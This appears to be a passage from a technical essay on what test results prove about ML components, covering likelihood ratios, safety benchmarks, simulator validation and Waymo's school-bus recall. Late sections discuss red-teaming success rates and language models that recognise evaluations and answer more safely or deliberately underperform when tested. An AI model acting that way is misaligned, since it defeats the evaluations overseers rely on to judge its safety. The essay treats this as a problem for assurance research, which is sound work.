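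The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which two teams start with the same detector and budget. One team would use random tests and the other targeted tests, and both would repair what they find. Independent testers would then compare the two detectors on a fresh random sample from real use. Frankl and colleagues consider such parallel campaigns prohibitively expensive for ordinary software. Automatic retraining might make the repairs cheaper, but measuring the outcome would still take a lot of data. If the detectors failed on 37 and 82 images per million, a sample of 10,000 would probably show no failures for one or both of them. A million labelled images would be enough to show the difference between those two detectors. But luck affects which failures a single campaign finds, so the teams would have to repeat the whole experiment several times to learn which method is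 better.

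## How much does a clean result or a single failure prove?

When a component passes its tests, either it is safe or the tests were too weak to reveal the danger. The likelihood ratio measures how well a result distinguishes between these possibilities. It compares how probable the result is in each case:

Λ = P(result if the component is unsafe) / P(result if it is safe)

By Bayes' theorem, an assessor updates her odds that the component is unsafe by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio Λ. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the component is safe, and a ratio above 1 is evidence that it is unsafe. If the ratio is 1, the result was equally likely whether the component is safe or unsafe, so her odds should not change.

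Suppose an unsafe detector has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests with wheelchair users, while a safe one almost always passes. A safe detector is then about 20 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass turns even odds into odds of about 20 to 1 that the detector is safe. Testing on a million images without a wheelchair user would not change the odds, because a detector that is unsafe around wheelchair users would be as likely to pass as a safe one.

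### Would the tests have found the fault?

Bertolino and Strigini apply this reasoning to ordinary programs. They define testability, written here as h, as the probability that a single test reveals a fault if the program has one. A faulty program passes T independent tests with probability (1 − h)^T, and a program without faults always passes. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore (1 − h)^T. If P is the prior confidence that the program has no faults, the confidence after the tests is

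P / [P + (1 − h)^T × (1 − P)]

A 95% confidence level does not mean that a program that passes its tests has a 95% chance of being fault-free. Suppose 200 of 10,000 programs have no faults, and each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing the tests. About 490 faulty programs would pass along with the 200 fault-free ones. Only 29% of the passing programs would be fault-free, although a tester could claim "95% confidence" in each of them.

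The value of h also matters a great deal. The table applies their formulas to a program with a 10% prior chance of having no faults, after 1,000 clean tests drawn from real use:

| Chance that a test reveals the fault | Likelihood ratio | Chance of no fault | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 11% | 0.00009 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 23% | 0.0008 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.14 | 45% | 0.0011 |
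| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 99.96% | 0.000004 |

The last column rises before it falls. Faults that random tests find easily also cause frequent failures in use, so one that remains after a program passes is more dangerous. Bertolino and Strigini therefore reject the advice to design software so that faults cause failures more often. They recommend making faults easier to notice without making failures more frequent, for example by checking internal state as well as output during tests. A comparable check on a pedestrian detector would record how far each recognised person's score was above the threshold, since a narrow margin is a warning even when the answer is correct.

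Their definition of testability also includes the chance that the tester notices the error. If wrong labels hide half of a detector's misses, h falls by half, and the tester needs about twice as many clean tests to reach the same likelihood ratio.

Almost all learned components fail sometimes, so comparing one with a perfect component is of limited use. An assessor usually wants to know whether the component's failure rate is acceptable.

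### What 520 clean prompts show

Kaur compares two rates of harmful answers from a language model, a higher one that would be unacceptable and a lower one that would be acceptable. The lower rate is usually half the higher one, because a 50% reduction is, according to Kaur, the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts is

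(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

An assessor who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance after the clean result. The result's upper bound of 0.57% does not help her choose between them, since both rates are below it.

The next table gives the number of clean, independent prompts that would reduce the odds of the higher rate by a given factor:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Odds halved | Odds divided by 10 | Odds divided by 100 |
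|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The reduction an assessor needs depends on her prior odds and on how much harm a mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, she should release it only when the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If she starts from even odds, she needs the reduction shown in the last column.

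Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers would raise the measured rate, perhaps enough for testing to be informative. But the test would then measure how often borderline answers occur, and the assessor would need a further argument linking them to the catastrophic ones.

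These numbers depend on which two rates are compared. For rates of 1% and 0.05%, the same 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.007, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. A developer should therefore state which two rates a clean result is meant to distinguish.

### When one failure is good news

Kaur makes the surprising claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At a rate of 1%, with 520 prompts, it carries about 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. The calculation is correct, but the comparison is misleading, as the likelihood ratios for different numbers of harmful answers show:

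| Harmful answers in 520 | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 12 |

A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers on average, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three. One harmful answer is fewer than we would expect from either model, so it too is evidence for the lower rate. Kaur's comparison at 1% is therefore between two results that both favour safety, and, as expected, zero failures favour it more strongly than one failure does. Kaur acknowledges in the body of the paper that one failure can favour the safer hypothesis, but in the abstract simply describes the clean result as "outweighing a single reproduced failure".

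The claim holds in a more meaningful sense for a narrow range of rates. When there are 520 prompts and the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%, a single failure is evidence of danger, but a clean result is stronger evidence of safety. At 0.2%, for example, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by 1.7, and one failure multiplies them by 1.2. Below that range, the failure is the stronger evidence.

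A single failure proves much more when the claim is that the component never does something. If a developer says that a model cannot give working instructions for a nerve agent, one confirmed set of instructions refutes the claim. Kaur treats this as a separate question about whether any method can elicit the harmful output from the model. If the test procedure wrongly reports such an output 1% of the time, a reproduced finding can multiply the odds that the model is capable of it by as much as 100. A clean result on ordinary prompts barely changes those odds, because a capable model would probably pass too.

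One missed pedestrian can prove that a detector sometimes misses pedestrians, but still be only weak evidence that its miss rate is higher than permitted.

### Attacks that also succeed on safe models

A skilled attack can provide far more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-teaming procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the procedure fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe models on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence.

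The procedure's success rate against unsafe models is not enough to judge it by:

| Success on unsafe models | Success on safe models | Ratio if the attack fails | Ratio if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

An attack that works on nearly every model reveals little about any particular one. A team that reports a 90% attack success rate may have found a dangerous model, or it may be using a procedure and a judge that would produce "harmful" results for almost any model.

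Evidence from several runs can accumulate, but only if the runs are independent. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. Independent repetition means starting again with a different operator or random seed.

A second failed run on the same model may add little evidence. Suppose the procedure fails on 10% of unsafe models because it never works on those models. A second run would then almost certainly fail too, so the ratio would stay near 0.11. If instead each run has an independent 10% chance of failing on any unsafe model, two failed runs reduce the ratio to about 0.01. To distinguish these cases, testers would have to run the procedure repeatedly on each of several models.

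### Practising on models known to be unsafe

Kaur says the figures of 90% and 10% are illustrations and do not describe any published procedure. To measure the success rate on unsafe models, testers need reference models they know are unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them. Developers of a pedestrian detector, for example, could train a version without images of wheelchair users and check whether the test set exposes the weakness.

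A handful of reference models would not be enough to establish how much a failed attack proves. Suppose a procedure succeeds against nine of ten unsafe models and one of ten safe ones. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100% on unsafe models, and from nearly 0% to about 45% on safe ones. If the true rates were 56% and 45%, a failed attack would be 0.8 times as likely against an unsafe model as against a safe one, which would make it slightly weaker evidence of safety than the 520 clean prompts.

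In an experiment by Kim and colleagues on coverage metrics, the ordinary test images exposed 44 of 101 deliberately flawed image classifiers. If every sound network passed the same test, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 57/101, or 0.56. An assessor who started with even odds that a network had a flaw of this kind would still put the chance at 36% after it passed.

Deliberate flaws may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Bertolino and Strigini raised this problem in 1996 about "seeding", in which testers plant simple faults in a program to estimate its testability. They consider the method untrustworthy for complex software, where many failures have subtle causes such as mismatches between modules. Two faults can also hide each other, so that a program fails less often with both than with either one alone. Likewise, a model deliberately trained to be dangerous may be more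 obviously dangerous than one that became so by accident.

A language model may also behave better when it recognises a test. If the model under test does this but the reference model does not, a clean result is weaker evidence than the measured rate suggests. In the extreme case, an unsafe model recognises every test and gives only harmless answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many prompts are used.

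Outsiders often lack even the basic figures. In a preliminary review of nine public reports by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate given with exact numbers of both failures and tests. Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the laboratory of a security company. Its mathematics is simple enough to check by hand and depends on a statistical result from 1983, but the rates a developer would have to put into it are uncertain.

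### From a failure to its cause

A likelihood ratio based on the number of failures ignores what those failures have in common. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian who is carrying an umbrella at dusk. A tester who only counts adds one to the total. A tester who investigates might suspect that the umbrella hides the outline of the head, or that the detector needs more light. These explanations predict different results in new tests:

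| Suspected cause | Misses with an umbrella by day | Misses without an umbrella at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella hides the head | 70% | 2% |
| Too little light | 2% | 70% |

If the tester photographs someone with an umbrella at midday and the detector misses that person too, the miss is 35 times as probable under the umbrella explanation as under the other. One well-chosen test can distinguish the two causes because they lead to such different results. By contrast, 520 clean prompts do little to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because a clean result is likely under both.

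A diagnosis also lets the developer predict failures in untested places. If one image in 500 shows an umbrella, this weakness adds about 0.14 percentage points to the miss rate. In a rainy city where one image in 20 shows an umbrella, it would add 3.5 points. The developer could not predict that increase from an overall failure rate measured in dry weather. The diagnosis also helps the developer decide what to do next, such as collecting more images of people with umbrellas or slowing the car in the rain.

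Clean results are also stronger evidence after a diagnosis. Suppose the developer retrains the detector and it recognises the person with an umbrella in each of ten new images. If it still missed 70% of people with umbrellas, the chance of it recognising all ten would be 0.3^10, or about six in a million, provided that the images are independent. Ten random images would probably not include an umbrella. The new images must not have been used in the retraining, or the detector may only have learned to recognise those ten scenes.

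The true cause of a failure can be hard to identify even in a conventional program, because several different changes may stop the same failure. Causes are even less distinct in a trained network. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained networks on one group of similar errors, the retraining also corrected more than a quarter of the errors in other groups.

The umbrella could also be one example of a wider problem. The detector might miss people in large hats or carrying boxes on their shoulders, so the tester should test those cases before recording "umbrellas" as the cause. Even a convincing diagnosis does not show how many other causes remain.

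### Removing doubts one at a time

Eliminative argumentation bases an assurance case on the search for possible causes of failure. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose that confidence in a claim should grow as people identify and remove specific reasons to doubt it. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that scientists should establish a theory by ruling out the ways it could be false.

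They distinguish three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt. For the claim that a detector recognises wheelchair users, supported by 300 clean tests, these might be:

| Kind of defeater | What it challenges | Example | Possible way to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | The detector misses wheelchair users seen from behind | Test views from behind |
| Undermining | The evidence | Some of the labels are wrong | Have a second team label the images |
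| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The 300 images show only three people | Add many more people |

Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a medical device whose keypad must have unambiguous markings. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and the logs show no user errors. The researchers list six doubts about this evidence, including that the experts may have reviewed an old design and that the logs may be inaccurate. The developers remove four of the doubts, but the users in the trial may still have been atypical, and so may the conditions in which they used the device. The researchers write this level of confidence as 4|6, read "four out of six", and call it a "Baconian probability", after Francis Bacon. It is not a fraction, and they say it has little or nothing to do with the ordinary probability that the claim is true.

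In this theory a successful test is "by itself, meaningless" and gains meaning only from the doubt it removes, which is too strong as a general claim. It is true of a clean result on images that could not have revealed the suspected weakness, because that result has a likelihood ratio of 1. But by the zero-failure bound, 3,000 clean random tests are good evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000, even if nobody has suggested a cause. A defender could list "the failure rate is above one in 1,000" as a doubt, but then operational testing would remove it in the usual way.

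Eliminative argumentation and statistical testing also treat repetition differently. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose work is one source of eliminative argumentation. To find out whether bees can distinguish colours, the biologist Karl von Frisch tested whether they would return to food on a piece of blue cardboard. He also varied the shape and smell of the food source, in case the bees were using those instead. Repeating the original test could expose a mistake in it, but no number of repetitions would rule out smell. In Cohen's system, support for a claim increases only when the claim survives a test in a new kind of circumstance.

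For a pedestrian detector, another 3,000 ordinary images would lower the upper bound on the failure probability but would not raise Cohen's measure of support. A few hundred images in fog would raise that measure if the detector passed and nobody had tested it in fog before. An assessor who wants to know how often the detector fails still needs the statistical bound.

Graydon objects to calculating with counts of removed doubts. Cohen's system orders tests by importance, with each test including all the earlier ones, so passing more of them gives a higher rank, but the rank does not show how much better the support is. An unordered list of doubts does not even provide a rank. A developer could split "poor light" into dusk, dawn, night and tunnels, remove all four doubts, and appear to have made four times as much progress. Goodenough and colleagues partly avoid this by paying most attention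 to the doubts that remain, but one remaining doubt about wheelchair users may matter more than five about log file format.

### Doubts that nobody listed

The more serious objection is that the list of doubts may be incomplete. Goodenough's 2015 slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describe an eliminative argument as one that identifies "all sources of doubt", but no developer can be sure of having done that. If nobody thinks of umbrellas, a detector that misses people carrying them could still be approved after every doubt on the list has been removed.

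Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise further doubts. They reply that developers have to stop somewhere with any method, and that a written list of doubts at least lets a reviewer see where they stopped. In their keypad example, they also include a separate doubt that the developers may have overlooked a design error.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, show how a specific doubt can improve an argument. An electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A reviewer objects that this is not enough, because any part might soon fail. The electrician then has to extend the claim to cover the future and find evidence of how long each part will last. The reviewer could raise this objection because she had thought of a specific omission, whereas a general suspicion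 that something was missing would have given the electrician nothing to investigate.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby prefer arguments that support a safety claim directly, and use defeaters to challenge them. By default, they calculate the doubt about a conclusion by adding the doubts about its parts, including doubt that the parts cover everything. If an assessor has 2% doubt about each of three parts and 5% doubt that the list is complete, her total doubt is 11%. Better evidence about the three parts could not reduce it below 5%. The researchers use such figures to decide where more work is needed, not to approve a system, and they note that the underlying hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect".

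Random tests from real use offer a partial answer, because the upper bound they support on the failure rate includes failures from causes that nobody has listed. Failures in a random sample can also show how complete the list is. Suppose a sample produces 20 independent failures, and the developers had already listed the causes of 19. The remaining one suggests that unlisted causes account for about 5% of all failures, although the true share could plausibly be as high as 22%. The developers must write the list before they see the failures, because it is easy to find a plausible cause afterwards. A very reliable detector would produce too few failures for this check, so its developers would have only the upper bound.

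## Do test results carry over to real use and to changed software?

Random tests can reveal failures that nobody has listed, but only if the inputs come from the conditions in which the component will work. Testers often have to take inputs from somewhere else, such as a simulator, a public test set or last winter's traffic. Developers may also change the component after the tests. In either case, an assessor needs a reason to believe that the results still apply.

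### Linking the tests to real use

Kaur argues that testing without failures on one distribution of inputs puts no upper bound on the failure rate under another. Suppose a component fails on every input in one region and on no others. If the tests almost never include inputs from that region and real use almost always does, the component will pass its tests and then fail nearly all the time in use. For example, a detector that works only in daylight would pass a million daytime tests and miss everyone on a night route.

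An assumption about how real use differs from the tests can restore a bound. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability in the tests, and suppose that no input is more than M times as common in use as in the tests. Then

θ in use = Σ p(x) · φ(x) ≤ M × Σ q(x) · φ(x) = M × θ in the tests

After n clean tests, the upper bound on the failure probability in use is about 3M/n, where M is the largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in the tests. If night images make up 20% of use but only 1% of the tests, and the tests otherwise match use, M is 20, and 3,000 clean tests support a bound of 2% instead of 0.1%. If the tests include no night images, M is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

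An assessor can also assume that the component fails every time in the unfamiliar part of real use, as Kläs and colleagues did with German cars on French roads. If the tests fairly represent 98% of use and the other 2% is unlike anything in them, she adds that 2% to the failure-rate bound from the tests. With 3,000 tests and no failures, the total is about 2.1%, and more tests of the same kind would not bring it below 2%.

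Both calculations require facts about real use that the test results cannot supply.

### Safety benchmarks and 9,089 user queries

Kaur examined how closely two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble what people ask language models. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, similar to AdvBench. The comparison used 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection. One similarity score used the words in each text, and another used a neural network's representation of its meaning.

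On average, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the user queries. On the word-based score, their average similarity was 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. On the meaning-based score, it was 0.19 and 0.055.

This is weaker evidence of a problem than it may seem, because the queries represent ordinary use, not attacks. A collection of requests for bomb-making instructions should differ from ordinary requests for recipes and coding help, but it could still closely resemble what real attackers type. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

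The similarity scores also cannot provide a value for M in the formula above, because two prompts may share nearly all their words and still produce different answers. A benchmark could therefore score as similar to real use but omit a phrase that causes failures. Kaur's comparison does show that the link between benchmarks and ordinary use cannot be assumed.

### Checking a simulator against the road

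Testers can run as many dangerous encounters as they want in a simulator, but the failure rate they measure is for a simulated car on a simulated road. Zhao and colleagues propose running comparable scenarios in simulation and in the real world, and accepting the simulator only if the two failure rates are very likely to be close. The testers decide in advance how close the rates must be and how likely it must be that they are that close.

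In their invented example, a failure means a near miss, and the testers require a 95% probability that the rates agree within two percentage points. They observe 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The difference is 1.15 points, and its standard error is

√(0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88 points. A normal distribution centred on the observed difference, with this spread, has 83% of its area within two points of zero. The simulator therefore fails the check. The testers first run more simulations and then improve the simulator:

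| Simulated scenarios | Near misses | Simulated rate | Probability of agreement within two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 0.83 |
| Increased to 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 0.91 |
| 2,000 with an improved simulator | 58 | 2.90% | Just above 0.95 |

Most of the improvement in the second row comes from the higher rate of near misses in the additional runs. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, 4,000 runs would have raised the probability only to 0.84, and unlimited runs only to 0.85. The 500 road scenarios account for about 86% of the variance, so more simulation cannot remove much of the uncertainty.

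The testers run the improved simulator 50,000 times and see 1,415 near misses. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 2.69% to 2.98%, but it applies only to the simulator's near-miss rate. With the permitted error of two percentage points in either direction, the rate on the road could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%. The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower range of about 1.8% to 5%. The simulations therefore add nothing to the estimate of the overall rate, although they may still have found failures worth repairing.

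The check works even less well for rare failures. If a car fails in one scenario in 100,000, a sample of 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures. A simulator that cannot reproduce the failure will also record none, so the two failure rates will match. Even matching rates above zero can hide a problem, since the near misses might involve cyclists on the road but pedestrians in the simulator.

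Zhao and colleagues regard a failed check as a good sign that the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample unrepresentative, but they do not regard a passed check as proof of accuracy. For that, they would add evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it. They also note that missing a real hazard in simulation, which may kill someone, is more serious than simulating a crash that could never happen on the road, which wastes an engineer's time.

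### From winter to summer

Road test results can also go out of date even if the software doesn't change. A car that has driven safely through autumn and winter will meet less rain in summer but perhaps more glare from the sun. Its operator could count all the earlier evidence or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes an approach between these two, based on conservative Bayesian inference.

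Their assessor wants to claim that the car will fail in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Before seeing any results, she is 80% confident, separately for each season, that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. She is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

After 200 clean summer scenarios, her confidence in the claim is 84.4% if she ignores the winter results. Including 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, so each counts for roughly an eighth of a summer scenario.

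More winter driving soon stops helping. The assessor still sees a 10% chance that summer is worse than winter, and if it is, a perfect winter record does not show that the car is safe in summer. She could reduce that 10% by studying weather and traffic data. However, even if summer has a smaller share of difficult scenarios, the car could fail more often then, because it might handle rain well and low sun badly.

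The eight-to-one exchange rate depends on the invented numbers, and I would be cautious about using it even as an example. For the same prior and 200 clean summer scenarios, the standard formula for conservative Bayesian inference gives 82.7% rather than the paper's 84.4%, and the paper omits the proof of its theorem. The qualitative result is more convincing: old evidence deserves some credit, but less than new evidence and only up to a limit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed throughout and leave updates to future work.

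### Records that leave out the kind of failure

An operator's records may not contain the details that a later assessment needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that approves or blocks a car's planned manoeuvres. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by approving a dangerous one, but some records give only the total number of failures without distinguishing the two types.

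If there were no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. If there was at least one, an assessor with the less detailed record may reach a more optimistic conclusion, even if she uses the least favourable prior that fits her beliefs.

Suppose she is 90% confident that the monitor is good, meaning that its total failure rate is very low, but has no evidence about each kind of failure separately. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor's few failures are all false alarms, so it never approves a dangerous manoeuvre. If the record shows that this monitor did approve one, her worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no number of later correct decisions can restore it. If the record shows only "one failure", that failure could be a false alarm from a good monitor, and her confidence can recover.

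The assessor can avoid the zero if she has grounds to say that even a good monitor sometimes makes each kind of error. But she may still need far more evidence when the record gives the kind of failure than when it doesn't. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the kind of failure needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who doesn't. At ten decisions a second, a fleet of 3,000 cars would have to drive continuously for more than ten years to make that many. Salako and Muhammad chose these targets for illustration, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a less detailed record gives a more cautious result. They recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of failure kinds and using the lowest.

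If the monitor blocks a manoeuvre and the car brakes safely, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Investigators have to simulate it, so an inaccurate simulation can affect even evidence from the road.

Salako and Muhammad also examine the assumption that decisions are independent. When they allow for doubt about this assumption, a longer run without failures at first raises the worst-case confidence but eventually lowers it. A very long run could mean that the monitor is reliable, or that the car has spent a long time in easy conditions.

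### One software release and the school buses

Changing the software raises a problem similar to a change of season. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if their outputs differ. Under unchanged conditions, its failure probability is therefore at most the old version's plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If earlier tests support a bound of one failure in 10,000 images, and the versions disagree on one image in 200, the bound for the new version is about 0.5% until someone checks the disagreements.

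That method works better for single images than for driving. Once a new version brakes where the old one did not, what the car encounters afterwards also changes, so a recording of the old drive no longer shows what would happen next.

Waymo encountered this problem with a release dated 20 August 2025. American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, and every state requires drivers to stop for these signals. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

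Waymo gives this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company says the feature had never caused this behaviour before the August release. No amount of driving with earlier versions could have revealed the fault.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Waymo found that event through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in similar events and identified the cause. Waymo validated a fix and sent it to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it reported the matter as a recall of 3,067 vehicles, with 12 related citations and no collisions.

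People outside Waymo were also finding violations. Some school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, and the Austin school district had installed one such system, BusPatrol, according to School Transportation News. Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, reports that the district had documented 19 incidents by 24 November. In one, a student who had just walked in front of the car was reportedly still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

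NHTSA had opened its investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In the incident, a Waymo car came out of a side street and drove around a stopped bus, close to students who were getting off.

The August release may not explain every case. Waymo attributes 12 citations to it, but Austin alone had counted 19 incidents. Atlanta's schools reported six more that had happened since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any incident that happened before the cars received the new software must have had another cause.

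### After the November fix

Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that the updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But by 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children get on and off buses, but the spokesman said Waymo refused. That restriction would have prevented violations at those times even if nobody had diagnosed their cause.

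A different kind of failure occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

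Five non-Waymo vehicles passed the same bus while it was loading. Human drivers clearly break this rule too, and Waymo's claim to be better than them could be true. Testing the claim would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed illegally. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), nearly six weeks before the January incident, NHTSA asked Waymo for both figures for its vehicles and for details of the remote assistants' role.

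Two days later, another reported incident occurred in Austin, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one more on 25 March. Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. It covered 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

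Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That record is hard to judge without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met, especially as the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A violation also leads to a citation only if a camera or a witness records it and someone follows it up. If the cars had met 3,000 stopped buses with working cameras, and the authorities had cited every violation, the zero-failure bound would be one violation in 1,000 encounters.

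### Which tests could have caught the faults?

The August fault caused no crashes, so a fleet's crash rate would not have exposed it. Counting violations would have worked better. Waymo noticed the rise in violations within weeks, but by then its cars were passing buses carrying children.

Ordinary driving before release would have taken a long time to reveal the fault. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a test fleet would have needed about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering at least one such event. The true figure is probably lower, since some violations must have gone uncited.

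A targeted test could have been much quicker. If the fault appeared in 2% of encounters with a stopped school bus, about 150 varied simulations of such encounters would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. Engineers could have repeated them for every release, whether or not they expected the change to affect buses. But the simulations would have had to continue after the car stopped, because a test that ends in a pass as soon as the car is stationary would miss a car that later drives on.

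Testing the new prediction software alone might also have missed the fault. The fault arose when the software's output reached the older feature for keeping out of the way, so engineers needed to test the two together.

Even the complete driving software could have passed a simulated version of the January encounter. The car stopped and sent a sensible question to a remote assistant, and if the simulator had supplied the correct answer, the car would presumably have stayed where it was. To find this weakness, testers would have had to include the remote assistants in the test, with their usual video and response time, and preferably without telling them which calls were tests.

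| Evidence | Fault in the August release | Wrong answer in January |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per mile | Would miss it | Would miss it |
| Violations per stopped bus in real use | Would find it, after release | Would find it, after release |
| Simulated bus encounters for each release | Could find it before release | Would miss it if the simulated answer is always right |
| Staged encounters with real remote assistants | Could find it before release | Could find it, given enough calls |

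The last method is the most realistic and probably the most expensive. If assistants gave a wrong answer on one call in 100, testers would need about 300 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. They would also have to decide when to repeat the test, since a new screen layout or a heavier workload could change the error rate even if the car stayed the same.

### Language models that recognise a test

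A pedestrian detector produces the same output for a staged scene as for a real one if the images are the same. A language model's prompt, however, can contain signs that it is a test, so the model can give safer answers in tests than in use. Kaur cites earlier work on models that deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, but does not estimate how often this happens.

In Kaur's comparison, even a score based on words separated benchmark prompts from ordinary queries, so a language model can probably distinguish them too.

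How much this weakens a clean result depends on whether the model recognises individual prompts or the test as a whole. Take an unsafe model that answers 1% of prompts harmfully when it does not recognise a test and never does so when it does. Compare it with a safe model that never gives a harmful answer. The likelihood ratios for a clean result are:

| Recognition by the unsafe model | 520 prompts | 5,200 prompts |
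|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | Practically 0 |
| Each prompt separately, with 90% probability | 0.59 | 0.006 |
| The whole test at once, with 20% probability | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the model recognises each test prompt separately, testers can compensate by using ten times as many. More prompts do not help if it recognises the test as a whole. In that case, an assessor who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe will still put the probability at 17% after 520 clean prompts or a million.

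Targeted tests have the same weakness, and may be easier for a model to detect because testers build them around unusual and dangerous requests. In Kaur's hypothetical red-teaming procedure, a failed attack had a likelihood ratio of 0.11. If there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model detects the attack and gives only harmless answers, the ratio rises to 0.31.

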